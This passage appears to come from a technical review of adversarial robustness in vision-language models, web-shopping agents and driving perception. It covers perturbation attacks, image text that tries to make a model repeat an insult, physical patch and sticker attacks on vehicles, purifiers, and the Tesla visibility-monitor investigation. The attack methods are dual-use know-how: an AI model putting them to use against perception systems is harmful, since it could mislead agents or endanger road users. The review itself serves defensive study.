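McDonald and colleagues suspected that the image encoder was limiting the benefit of reasoning. They compared three versions of LLaVA-v1.5, an open vision-language model. The original had no adversarial training. FARE-LLaVA's encoder was fine-tuned on perturbations of up to 2/255. Delta2-LLaVA had adversarial training at 8/255 both when its encoder learned from web images and when the whole model learned to follow instructions about pictures. Under attack at 4/255, the original scored 0% on VQAv2, a standard set of questions about photographs, while FARE-LLaVA scored 23% and Delta2-LLaVA scored 61%.

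In the white-box test, the model had to name one property of an object in one word, such as the shape of a ball. PGD tried to make it answer "cube". The prompt told the model to trust the accompanying text if it conflicted with the picture, and the text was "A round soccer ball sits in the grass", repeated up to five times. This repetition stood in for longer reasoning, because LLaVA has no special training in reasoning at length. The table gives the average number of PGD steps needed for a successful attack, over four pictures and three properties:

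| Model | Budget | No instruction | Text once | Text five times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 16/255 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 | No success in 100 |
| LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE-LLaVA | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

At the larger budget, the repeated text more than doubled the work needed to attack Delta2-LLaVA. The perturbations that eventually succeeded made the ball look boxy, whereas those against the original LLaVA looked like noise. A budget of 64/255 is a quarter of the brightness range, which lets an attacker redraw the object, so "cube" may no longer have been clearly wrong.

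The test provides little evidence about correcting perception, because the text gave away the right answer. It measures whether a model follows the text when the picture contradicts it, and an operator who already had such a text would not need to ask the model. The extra work was also modest, since 63 steps is far fewer than Li and colleagues used against DiffPure. Part of the increase may come from the length of the prompt alone. On one picture of a ball, random tokens in place of the sentence raised Delta2-LLaVA's count from 15.5 steps to 27.5.

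Another test used a picture containing an insult that the attacker wanted the model to repeat. Telling the model to ignore text in the picture made the attack clearly harder only against Delta2-LLaVA, and only when the researchers had written the start of its reply.

### Reasoning with a more robust encoder

McDonald and colleagues then used Attack-Bard again to test reasoning more directly. Each model chose a category either immediately or after writing a description of the image. The LLaVA models chose from 30 categories, and two much larger models chose from 1,000.

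| Model | Clean, immediate | Clean, with reasoning | Attacked, immediate | Attacked, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 69.5% | 82.0% | 38.0% | 44.5% |
| FARE-LLaVA | 61.5% | 71.0% | 56.0% | 65.5% |
| Delta2-LLaVA | 62.0% | 72.5% | 62.0% | 73.0% |
| Llama-3.2-Vision-90B | 63.5% | 68.5% | 27.0% | 27.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-72B | 57.0% | 67.5% | 13.0% | 18.0% |

On attacked pictures, the gain from reasoning met the strict threshold for statistical significance (p below 0.01) only for the two models with adversarial training. However, the original LLaVA gained 6.5 points (p = 0.042), which is hard to distinguish from FARE-LLaVA's 9.5 points on only 200 pictures. Delta2-LLaVA's results are more informative because it scored 62.0% on both clean and attacked pictures without reasoning. The perturbations therefore had no overall effect on its accuracy, so there was no overall loss of accuracy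 for reasoning to reverse.

The researchers also tested InternVL 3.5, a 20-billion-parameter model trained to reason at length, and fixed the number of tokens it used for reasoning. With the original encoder, accuracy on Attack-Bard barely improved as the reasoning grew to thousands of tokens. It improved significantly after brief adversarial fine-tuning of the encoder. In its reasoning about a picture of a weevil, a beetle with a long snout, the fine-tuned model noted the snout 28 times. The original model mentioned it four times, concluded that it was absent and answered incorrectly. The attack again used transferred perturbations, so the experiment does not measure how well the fine-tuned model would withstand an attacker who had its weights.

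### Why the encoder matters

McDonald and colleagues propose that extra computation helps more when the components of an attacked image resemble the model's training data. A model that has learned about perturbed images and about following instructions can combine the two skills to follow instructions on perturbed images. Models that are already robust should therefore gain the most from extra computation. The FARE-LLaVA results fit this account, since the text helped more at 16/255, which is closer to the model's training, than at 64/255.

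A simpler explanation is that reasoning improves accuracy whenever the encoder preserves an image's important details. Adversarial training preserves those details under attack, so reasoning helps as much as it would on a clean image, without correcting the attack. With reasoning, FARE-LLaVA gained 9.5 points on both clean and attacked images, and Delta2-LLaVA gained 10.5 points on clean images and 11.0 on attacked ones.

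The team found similar evidence in another experiment, in which the LLaVA models described pictures and Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose a category from the description alone. The original LLaVA described an attacked photograph of an American coot, a black water bird, as a picture of a person swimming. Claude chose "seashore" with either a little reasoning or a lot, because the description didn't mention a bird. Delta2-LLaVA described a black bird, possibly a duck, and more reasoning changed Claude's answer from "redshank" to "American coot".

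The InternVL results also complicate the idea that robust models gain the most. With almost no reasoning, the versions fine-tuned with smaller perturbations were the most accurate on attacked pictures, but some of them gained less from additional reasoning. McDonald and colleagues suggest that training had already captured most of the possible gain. A clearer test would attack a robust model until its accuracy fell to, say, 40%, and separately blur clean pictures until its accuracy fell equally far. If reasoning helped equally in both cases, the simpler explanation would be enough. Under either explanation, a designer should make the encoder robust before lengthening the reasoning.

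### Voting over reworded questions

If repeated answers to a question share the same error, varying the question might produce more independent answers. *PDA* (Xu, Luo and Liu, 2026) uses a language model that cannot see the image to reword a question in five ways and split each version into three simpler questions. For example, to help decide between "T-shirt" and "jeans", a simpler question might be which part of the body the garment covers. The vision-language model answers all 15 questions, the language model combines each group of three answers into one, and a vote over the five results determines the final answer.

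The researchers attacked LLaVA-1.5 with PGD at 2/255, and compared PDA with other methods on VQA-v2 and on ImageNet-D, a set of generated pictures of objects:

| Method | ImageNet-D | VQA-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 25% | 45% |
| Vote over several lines of reasoning | 32% | 49% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 53% | 51% |
| JPEG compression | 51% | 68% |
| Random changes to the image | 55% | 70% |
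| PDA | 57% | 75% |
| PDA with random changes to the image | 67% | 80% |

Voting over answers to an unchanged question helped little, which is expected if the errors come from the encoder. Step-by-step reasoning did much better on ImageNet-D than on VQA-v2, although Xu and colleagues call its gains limited in general. PDA raised accuracy on clean ImageNet-D pictures from 62.5% to 75.8%, so some of its gain on that dataset is unrelated to attacks.

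PDA kept at least 53% and 70% on the two sets when the attacker averaged gradients over rewordings and simpler questions. The attack was probably too weak for this to be strong evidence. When the budget quadrupled to 8/255, PDA lost three points on each set, and undefended LLaVA still scored 39% on VQA-v2. LLaVA scored 0% on that task at half that budget in the comparison by McDonald and colleagues. Attacking the encoder would be a useful further test, since the perturbation need not depend on the question's wording.

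### Visual errors without an attacker

Vision-language models also misread unaltered pictures. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. One question asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The questions form families of four close variants, and a model passes a family only if it answers all four correctly on each of four tries. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but passed only 85.8% of families on average.

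Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less with these errors than with errors on text and symbols. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that misjudged positions, directions or paths made up 31% of the errors and miscounted objects 23%. Each of the original questions had been answered incorrectly by at least one of five models from earlier in 2026, so the error rates are higher than they would be on typical easy questions.

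The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right 97.8% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get all 16 answers right in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Its errors must therefore cluster in a few families, where asking again is more likely to produce another error. Voting is less useful there, but it can still help with a question that the model gets right on most tries.

Newer models make fewer visual errors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT claims it's much better at understanding photos now* reports that GPT-6.2 scored 71.7% on OpenAI's test of image understanding, up from 47.4% for GPT-6. But *HumanSightBench* (2026) found remaining weaknesses across seven kinds of visual task that are easy for people.

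There is less evidence about inspecting an image again. Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) gave models tools for running code and inspecting scientific images. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 60% and GPT-6.1 Sol 59%, although Claude used the tools 3.6 times as often. Because these are different models, the comparison does not show what either would gain from inspecting more. *RECAP* (2026), a study of looking at images more than once, includes tests with noise, JPEG compression, missing patches and pasted icons, none of which is a computed perturbation. Nobody appears to have published an attack designed to survive a model's own cropping and zooming.

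### Purifying web pages for agents

If the encoder is the weak point, a system can repair the image before the encoder receives it. Lin, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (2026) with an agent, a model that acts on what it sees. The agent, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, had to pick a requested product from five on a shop page. The attacker altered the photograph of a wrong product by up to 64/255. The change was visible, but people could still recognise the product. Many of these changes could also survive the compression and resizing that websites apply to pictures.

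The strongest purifier was a version of Divide-and-Conquer (DC), a diffusion method that adds more noise where the encoder's activity is strongest and less elsewhere, then removes it. DC-4 does this in four steps, and DC-4+ uses more noise outside the main region. The table shows how often the agent chose correctly on 60 attacked pages:

| Defence | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker aware of it |
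|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression, quality 60 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Added noise | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion with one noise level | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4+ | 89.2% | 80.8% |

The filters that need little compute lost most of their accuracy once the attacker planned for them. The diffusion purifiers did much better, but the attack on them took only 60 steps, with two noise samples per step. Results with DiffPure suggest that a longer attack could lower their scores considerably. The sample was also small, and the 95% interval for DC-4 against an informed attacker is 45% to 70%.

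Estimating where or how strongly to purify did not help. DC-4 was about as robust when it treated the whole page the same way. Another method, SSNI, estimates a suitable noise level for each input. With SSNI, the agent chose correctly on 56.7% of pages, compared with 75.0% for a fixed noise level that lowered clean accuracy no more than SSNI did. SSNI's estimate barely rose on the altered photographs because the method barely distinguished smooth perturbations from ordinary picture content.

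Lin and colleagues also used photographs containing text that the agent had to read. Shrinking these to the diffusion model's usual 256 by 256 pixels lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points, whereas DC-4 lost 4.0 points when it processed overlapping tiles at full resolution. Attacks limited to the strokes of the letters succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area without text. An agent that zooms in on the relevant words or product photograph would therefore enlarge the pixels that an attacker has most reason to change.

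## Physical tests and systems in use

PatchCleanser and most other corrections described so far use a single image. A car or robot can use more evidence, including many frames of the same object and known limits on how fast things move. Many vehicles also carry radar, which measures distance and speed with radio waves, or lidar, which measures distance and shape with laser pulses.

### One mislabelled truck

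Suppose a self-driving car is following a truck at 40 mph. An attacker has mounted a screen on the back of the truck, displaying a pattern that makes the car's software label the truck as a person. If the car brakes hard in response, the vehicle behind may hit it.

The simplest check compares successive frames and ignores any label that appears only briefly. This filters out random errors, but the screen moves with the truck, so it can cause the same error in every frame.

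Comparing with other sensors is more useful here. Lidar shows a flat surface about two metres wide, which doesn't fit a pedestrian. The car still needs a rule for which sensor to rely on when they disagree.

Physical limits can reveal when a vision system has mistaken an object for a pedestrian. If a car is travelling at 40 mph and radar shows a constant gap to the object ahead, the object is also travelling at 40 mph, faster than anyone can run. In a traffic jam at 2 mph, this check would not reveal the mistake, because a person can walk at that speed.

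A stop sign is harder to check because it doesn't move, radar can't read it, and lidar can usually confirm only that a flat panel is there. If an attack misleads the camera, the car needs earlier frames, a second camera or a map to identify the sign.

The rule for combining sensors also matters. Suppose a camera misses 1% of pedestrians and a radar misses 5%, independently. A car that brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian misses only 0.05%, but it also brakes for every false alarm from either sensor. A car that brakes only when both agree brakes for fewer false alarms but misses almost 6% of pedestrians, and an attacker can hide a pedestrian from it by fooling just one sensor.

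### Checking motion against the label

PercepGuard, which Man, Muller and colleagues introduced in *That Person Moves Like A Car*, learns from driving videos how different objects move. The car's software draws a box around each object in every frame. A small recurrent network then predicts the object's category using only the position, height and width of its box over time. If the prediction differs from the label the software assigned from the pixels, PercepGuard raises an alarm. PercepGuard needs about five frames, or a sixth of a second of ordinary video. It raised false alarms for 5% of objects, which could mean several on a busy street.

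In simulated attacks that made cars look like people, PercepGuard caught more than 99% when the attacker didn't know about it. The rate fell to 85.7% when the attacker had its weights and used a large patch, because the patch could also make the box tall and narrow like a pedestrian's. A version that also used the car's own speed and the object's relative speed caught 99.4%, although this test used a different set of videos. When the attacker also falsified the speed sensor and lidar readings, that version caught 72.7%.

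Man and colleagues then tested the version with speed data on real vehicles. They either mounted a 40-inch monitor on the back of the vehicle in front or projected light onto that vehicle from the car behind. For the computed patches, the vehicles were 1 to 10 metres apart.

| Image shown | Device | Attacker aware of the check | Attacks that fooled the camera software | Of these, caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
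| Photographs of people | Monitor | No | 63.2% | 83.3% |
| Photographs of people | Projector | No | 58.8% | 100% |
| Photographs of stop signs | Monitor | No | 40.0% | 100% |
| Photographs of stop signs | Projector | No | 20.0% | 100% |
| Computed patch | Monitor | No | 52.2% | 100% |
| Computed patch | Projector | No | 27.3% | 100% |
| Computed patch | Monitor | Yes | 45.5% | 100% |
| Computed patch | Projector | Yes | 20.0% | 100% |

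In total, PercepGuard detected 43 of 45 successful attacks. Both misses happened at 2 mph, when a pedestrian could plausibly have moved the same way.

The physical test did not cover the conditions in which PercepGuard had performed worst in simulation. It used only the smallest patch size, at which PercepGuard had caught 98.7% of simulated attacks even by an informed attacker. Man and colleagues estimate that the largest size would need a 120-inch outdoor screen costing about $40,000. Sunlight was too bright for both devices, so the daytime tests took place in a parking garage.

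*VOGUES* describes a related check on whether an object's parts behave consistently over time. In physical and digital tests, the check caught 96.8% of attacks on average, with 3.3% false alarms. Attackers who knew about the check needed perturbations 30 times stronger than those in earlier attacks on object tracking.

Comparing frames can also expose false lidar readings. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) inserted a fake vehicle about 8 metres ahead in each of 362 recorded lidar frames. The check predicted where objects should be and flagged those that didn't match. It caught 91% to 98% of the fakes, depending on the measure. But a vehicle that appears 8 metres away in a single frame is easy to detect. An attacker could instead start the fake far away and bring it closer at a realistic speed.

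### Altered signs and production cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tried to hide stop signs and 25 mph signs from four production cars by putting stickers on the signs. The stickers came from three published attacks, computed on two publicly available models. Each run began about 50 metres from the sign, at 5 mph and in bright sunshine. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded every time, and both hid a stop sign from the same car. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers.

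Wang and colleagues suggest that the cars' memory is part of the reason. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, removed it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still responded as if the sign were there.

A car with this kind of memory needs to recognise a sign only once. If it has ten independent chances and a sticker defeats each one 90% of the time, the car will miss the sign completely only 35% of the time. The same memory makes fake signs more effective. A fake that fools the car 10% of the time will register at least once in ten chances 65% of the time. When Wang and colleagues took memory into account, some hiding attacks that had appeared to work 50% to 90% of the time succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model.

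However, the road results do not show that memory stopped the attacks. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and both successful attacks were on a car with memory. The perturbations may have transferred poorly to unfamiliar models. None of the attackers had planned for memory, and higher speeds would give a car fewer chances to see each sign.

### Misleading several sensors at once

Designers often expect a second sensor to expose an attack on the first. *Navigating Threats* (2024) explains why fooling both is difficult. Camera attacks often use stickers and lidar attacks often use lasers, so an attacker may need two sets of equipment. An attacker who wants a single object to fool both sensors has to model how its shape and surface affect the camera image and the lidar readings together.

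Researchers have nevertheless found such objects. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) challenged the assumption that an attacker cannot fool all the sensors at once. *Malicious Attacks against Multi-Sensor Fusion in Autonomous Driving*, by Zhu, Miao and colleagues, extended the attack to radar. On a real test vehicle, two small, cheap objects continuously hid another vehicle from a system that combined camera, lidar and radar.

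Comparing the sensors doesn't help here, because none of them detects the vehicle. Comparing frames could still reveal that a previously visible vehicle had suddenly vanished, but not if the objects had hidden it from the start.

An attacker may not need to fool every sensor. Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) attacked camera-lidar systems through the camera alone. These systems usually merge the sensors' data in one neural network, so false camera features can outweigh correct lidar features. Adding a sensor therefore provides a check only if the system also looks for disagreement between sensors and responds to it.

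### Monitors for glare, fog and dirt

Natural conditions can also blind a camera. Corruption benchmarks measure how fog affects accuracy, but a vehicle must also detect when its view is poor and respond in time. A runtime monitor estimates the quality of the view while the vehicle is moving and can then warn the driver, slow the vehicle, or stop it.

A warning alone may come too late. Suppose a driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and the car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. From 65 mph, the car needs about 104 metres to stop. If fog limits the view to 60 metres, the car has to slow to about 45 mph before any obstacle appears.

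The best public evidence on such a monitor in use comes from a US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) investigation of Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's driver-supervised assistance system. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), FSD relies only on cameras to see the road. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it added software to detect a degraded view and alert the driver.

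NHTSA identified nine crashes in poor visibility, one of them fatal. In the crashes it reviewed, the monitor failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare or airborne dust, or gave an alert only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records also include other crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these Full Self-Driving (FSD) lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

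Tesla began developing an update in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA also notes Tesla's public statement in April 2025 that a new way of processing camera signals, "direct photon counting", eliminates the degradation caused by glare. The agency still has concerns about the monitor, including the updated version.

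In March 2026, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis covering about 3.2 million vehicles, with six more incidents to examine. In July, the agency asked Tesla in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) how often the monitor had been right and wrong, how long it took to recognise poor visibility, and how much warning drivers received. It also asked why Tesla had changed an alert from red to yellow in 2024 and removed its chime, and requested material related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". The answers were due on 12 August. In October, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as still active.

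NHTSA has not yet reached a final conclusion about a defect. Its findings are good evidence that the monitor failed in particular crashes, but they don't show how often it worked.

A more sensitive monitor would probably cause more false alarms, and unnecessary braking has its own risks. In July 2026, NHTSA closed a separate investigation into unexpected braking by 695,000 Teslas because it found little evidence of a hazard, as Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports. An investigation of automatic braking in Freightliner trucks remains open. Land Line's *NHTSA: Automatic emergency braking 'has not progressed' as expected* (2026) reports that it began after 18 complaints of braking with no obstacle present, and that some trucks stopped completely in their lane.

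### What safety standards require

Vehicle safety standards treat broken components and inadequate perception as different problems. ISO 26262, the main international standard for vehicle electronics, covers malfunctions such as a failed camera. Manufacturers have to detect dangerous faults and bring the vehicle to a safe state in time. ISO 21448 covers failures that can occur even when every component works as designed, such as a neural network missing a truck because of glare. It requires manufacturers to identify conditions that expose the system's limits, reduce the risk, and look for new problems once the vehicles are on the road.

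ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies this approach to machine learning, covering training data, testing and monitoring in use. All three documents mainly describe a process and the evidence a manufacturer should gather, and none of them sets a minimum detection rate for a network's errors.

UN Regulation 157 requires an automated lane-keeping system to ask the driver to take over when it reaches its limits, and to stop the car if the driver does not respond. In the United States, a 2024 rule requires new light vehicles to have automatic emergency braking, including for pedestrians. Land Line reports that NHTSA has delayed the deadline for major manufacturers from September 2029 to September 2031 because the technology has progressed less than expected.

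### Why crash records are weak evidence

Crash records are incomplete. NHTSA believes that limitations in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting of crashes with FSD engaged. Published filings can also omit important details. *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median* (Lambert, 2026) describes a fatal crash for which Tesla confirmed that driver assistance was on, but other information was redacted. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) raises the same problem with three more cases. Without the redacted details, outsiders often cannot tell whether a camera failed, a monitor missed the failure, or a driver ignored a warning.

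Overall crash rates don't isolate the monitor's contribution either. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) cites Tesla's figures of 5.1 to 5.7 million miles between major collisions with FSD engaged, and about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features. These figures combine all weather conditions and leave out failures that a driver corrected in time to avoid a crash. Drivers may also choose to use FSD on easier roads.

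Serious crashes are so rare that even a large test gives little evidence about how often they happen in any one condition. To show with 95% confidence that major collisions happen less than once per 5 million miles, a fleet would have to drive about 15 million miles without one. If only 1% of driving takes place in glare or fog, collecting that many miles in those conditions would take about 1.5 billion miles of ordinary driving.

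Manufacturers rarely publish the counts needed for a more direct test, so NHTSA had to request them from Tesla. Even if every missed warning led to a crash, nine crashes could mean that a monitor missed nine of 18 dangerous situations or nine of 9,000.

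## Measurements of cost in accuracy and speed

Most corrections run on every image, so the errors and delay they add mainly affect images that nobody has attacked. Suppose attackers have altered 1 image in 10,000, and a purifier lowers clean accuracy by 3 percentage points but raises accuracy under attack from 0% to 60%. Over 10,000 images, it causes about 300 new errors and prevents 0.6 of an error on average. The purifier is worth using only if an error on an attacked image does at least 500 times as much harm as an ordinary error. An error might do that much harm in a face scanner that unlocks a building, but not in an app that sorts holiday photographs.

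### Costs side by side

Running times depend heavily on hardware and settings. In tests for *NADD*, DiffPure took 4.13 seconds per ImageNet picture on an H100, a data-centre processor. *Instant Adversarial Purification with Adversarial Consistency Distillation* (Lei, Yam and colleagues, 2024) reports about 11 seconds for DiffPure on another processor, with 150 noise levels instead of 100. Lee and Kim's purifier took 47 seconds on the H100. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) reports a little over 36 seconds for the same purifier on an RTX 3090, a much slower card, so the two teams probably used different settings.

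The table compares the main mechanisms. A dash means that there is no suitable figure.

| Mechanism | Work or time per image | Hardware | Change in clean accuracy | Clean images rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Nothing extra | – | −8.5 points (ImageNet) | None |
| Predify feedback, EfficientNetB0 | 15 rounds of updates | – | −1.9 points | None |
| Tent | One gradient step per batch | – | – | None |
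| DDA | 13.5 s | Not comparable | – | None |
| DiffPure | 4.13 s | H100 | – | None |
| Lee and Kim's eight rounds | 47.0 s | H100 | – | None |
| *NADD* | 1.08 s | H100 | – | None |
| DiffPure | About 11 s | As used by Lei and colleagues | −4.8 points | None |
| One-step purification | About 0.1 s | As used by Lei and colleagues | −2.9 points | None |
| Learned compression | 4 times the classifier's time | RTX 3090 | −19 points | None |
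| Signature-guided verifier | One run of a second network | – | – | About 5% |
| Randomized smoothing | 100 runs for an answer, 100,000 for a certificate | – | – | 12% with 100 runs |
| PatchCleanser | At least 36 runs | – | Less than 1 point lost | None |
| PDA | 15 questions instead of one | – | +13 points (ImageNet-D) | None |

Times can be ranked only if they come from the same study and hardware. The accuracy changes are only a rough guide because they come from different models and datasets.

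Few papers report memory use. The one-step purifier uses Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with an add-on that guides it. Together they have well over a billion parameters, compared with about 26 million for a ResNet-50. At two bytes per parameter, they need more than 2 GB, while a ResNet-50 needs about 50 MB. Corrections that compute gradients also have to store the network's intermediate results. Croce and colleagues had to test the self-supervised reversal with smaller batches to fit it on one processor instead of several.

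### From 2 to 518 times slower

Croce and colleagues also timed the nine corrections they attacked, comparing each with the same model without the correction. The differential equation took 2 times as long. Lowering a detector's score took 4 times as long with one step and 40 times as long with ten, and raising confidence in the first answer took 8 times as long. Raising the loss for all categories took 46 times as long, and closed-loop control took 59 times as long. The slowest were the generative purifier (176 times), the self-supervised reversal (407 times) and making altered copies agree (518 times).

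The slowest method tries eleven limits on the size of its correction. For each limit, it takes five gradient steps using two altered copies of the image, so it needs 110 forward and backward passes before it can classify the image. The number of passes doesn't always reflect running time, though. Closed-loop control needs only five forward and four backward passes but takes 59 times as long, presumably because it also has to rebuild the activity of every layer.

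Slower corrections were not reliably better, since the second slowest left its model slightly less robust than before.

### Faster purification

Diffusion purifiers are slow because they run a large network at every step. *NADD* uses a diffusion model that takes fewer, larger steps, 29 in all. It adds more noise than DiffPure, and keeps the object recognisable by pulling the image towards a random point a short distance from the input. The pull has to stop before the last steps. When it was left on to the end, it restored the perturbation too, and robust accuracy fell almost to zero.

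On ImageNet at 4/255, *NADD* scored 44.2% under AutoAttack, compared with 42.2% for Lee and Kim's eight rounds and 38.7% for DiffPure. With 512 test images, the standard error is about 2 points, so *NADD* may not be more robust than the eight rounds. But it was 43 times as fast with no measurable loss. All three scores may be too high, since AutoAttack is a poor test of randomised purifiers.

Lei and colleagues reduced noise removal to a single step by training Stable Diffusion to turn a noisy image directly into a clean one. They included attacked images in the training. During use, a simple edge detector supplies object outlines, which help the restored image keep its shapes. Restoration takes about 0.1 seconds, however much noise the system adds.

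The purifier's best-known score, 74.2% at 4/255, is only 3.4 points below its clean accuracy, but the score appears to come from perturbations computed on the classifier alone. The researchers also ran an attack through the purifier at 8/255, which left 59.0% accuracy with a ResNet-50 and 34.1% with a vision transformer. DiffPure scored 53.8% and 16.6% in the same test. However, the attack took only ten steps and did not average gradients over several runs to account for the purifier's random noise.

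The one-step purifier was trained on attacked images and DiffPure was not, so this comparison cannot show how much accuracy is lost by using fewer steps. The ADBM results are clearer evidence, since reducing its steps from five to one lowered accuracy by only two points under a much longer attack.

Other recent purifiers differ widely in speed. *DBLP* (2025) describes one that takes 0.2 seconds per ImageNet picture. *TARO* describes one that improves the image over many rounds, and lists the delay as a limitation. The operator also has to choose the strength of the correction for each type of attack.

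At 65 mph, a car travels 3 metres during a delay of 0.1 seconds, 31 metres during 1.08 seconds and 120 metres during 4.13 seconds. Adding processors lets a system handle more images per second, but it does not shorten the wait for any one image.

### Why most alarms are false

A detector usually needs little computing time, but it rejects good images. If a share q of images are attacked, and the detector catches a share d of them and raises false alarms on a share f of the rest, then the share of alarms that are real is

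q·d / ( q·d + (1 − q)·f )

Suppose 1 image in 10,000 is attacked, and a detector catches 95% of attacks but falsely flags 2% of clean images. Among a million images, it catches 95 of the 100 attacked ones and raises 19,998 false alarms, so only about 1 alarm in 200 is real. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000.

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more attacks. The signature-guided verifier caught about 43% of informed attacks on CIFAR-10 at a 5% false-alarm rate and 21.5% at a 1% rate. If 1 image in 10,000 were attacked, about 1 alarm in 1,200 would be real at the 5% rate and about 1 in 470 at the 1% rate.

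The right response to an alarm therefore depends on how much harm a false one would do. Asking for another photograph is a minor inconvenience, but blocking the sender is more serious, because with 2% false alarms, someone who uploads 100 ordinary pictures has an 87% chance of triggering at least one. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 frames per second would raise a false alarm every 1.7 seconds on average, so a vehicle cannot brake at every alarm.

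### Stopping when the answer is certain

A recurrent network can save time by stopping as soon as it is confident. Greco and colleagues tested this with their networks, which give a prediction at each of ten steps. After each step, they computed the prediction's entropy, which is low when the network is confident, and stopped the network once the entropy fell below a threshold.

The researchers tried 100 thresholds for each network and kept the one with the highest value of

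accuracy − (average number of steps / 10)

This rule treats one saved step as worth 10 percentage points of accuracy, which strongly favours speed. With the thresholds it selected, networks with feedback and dropout were about 10% less accurate and about twice as fast as networks with neither. Greco and colleagues call the higher thresholds of the networks with feedback and dropout more "cautious", but a higher threshold makes a network stop sooner, when it is less certain.

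Feedback may have contributed little directly to these quick answers. The networks stopped after about 1.1 to 2.3 steps on average, and feedback first arrives at the second step. The fastest networks must therefore have answered most pictures before receiving any. Training with feedback may have improved the first step instead. The study measures speed in steps rather than milliseconds, and a step with feedback uses extra layers.

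An attacker can exploit early stopping in two ways. A perturbation that makes the network confidently wrong at the first step prevents any later correction. A perturbation that keeps the entropy high makes the network run all ten steps, which wastes time even if the final answer is right.

### Running the slow correction only on suspicious images

A cascade applies the same idea to a whole system. A fast classifier and detector examine every image, and only those that raise an alarm go to the slow correction. If the fast stage takes 5 milliseconds, the correction takes 1,080, and 2% of images raise an alarm, the average time is

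5 + 0.02 × 1,080 = 26.6 milliseconds

The loss of clean accuracy also shrinks. A purifier that lowers accuracy by 3 points when it runs on every image would lower it by about 0.06 points when it runs only on flagged images, assuming those images are typical.

An attacker can avoid the correction by fooling the classifier without raising an alarm. The image then never reaches the purifier, so the purifier's robustness doesn't help. More than half of the informed attacks on the signature-guided verifier would succeed this way.

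An attacker can instead try to slow the system down. This is easier than causing a wrong answer, because the images only have to look suspicious and don't have to stay within a perturbation budget. If 5% of the images come from such an attacker and all of them raise an alarm, the average time triples to about 80 milliseconds. If every image raises an alarm, the average is about 1,085 milliseconds, 41 times the normal figure. Fog could have the same effect by making every frame look unusual just when a vehicle needs quick answers.

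An operator can limit how many images the slow path accepts, either per user or in total. If the system returns the fast classifier's answer for images over the limit, an attacker can use up the limit first and then send the adversarial image. Rejecting images over the limit is safer, but it lets the attacker deny service to other users.

### Slow defences are slow to test

Evaluators have to run a defence thousands of times to attack one image. Suppose they use 100 PGD steps with 20 gradients per step, each gradient takes three times as long as an ordinary run, and they process images one at a time. An attack on a 1.08-second purifier then takes 1.8 hours per image, or 38 days for 512 images. With a 0.1-second purifier, 512 images take three and a half days. A classifier that takes 5 milliseconds and has no randomness needs only one gradient per step, so 512 images take 13 minutes.

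Räber and colleagues found Lee and Kim's purifier slow to attack. They shortened it to nine diffusion steps, which weakened it, and still managed only 16 images per day on each A100 processor. At that rate, testing 5,000 images on one processor would take about ten months. They tested 64 images with a perturbation budget of 8/255. After allowing for errors on clean images, accuracy averaged about 20%, and only 9 of the 64 images withstood all 100 steps of the attack.

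In an earlier attack, which failed completely, the researchers trained a simpler network to imitate the purifier and computed gradients through that network. This took about 2,000 hours of processor time, and accuracy was 69% under attack, compared with 68% on clean images. If they had stopped there, the purifier would have seemed almost invulnerable.

Räber and colleagues' compression defence, which shrinks an image and rebuilds it with realistic detail, was fast enough to test against longer attacks. At 4/255, accuracy was 36.1% after 10 PGD steps, 20.8% after 100 and 19.2% after 400. Their claim that the defence is about as robust as diffusion purifiers relies on the ten-step attack. A purifier that is too slow to test against a longer attack may likewise keep a high score because it has only faced a short one.

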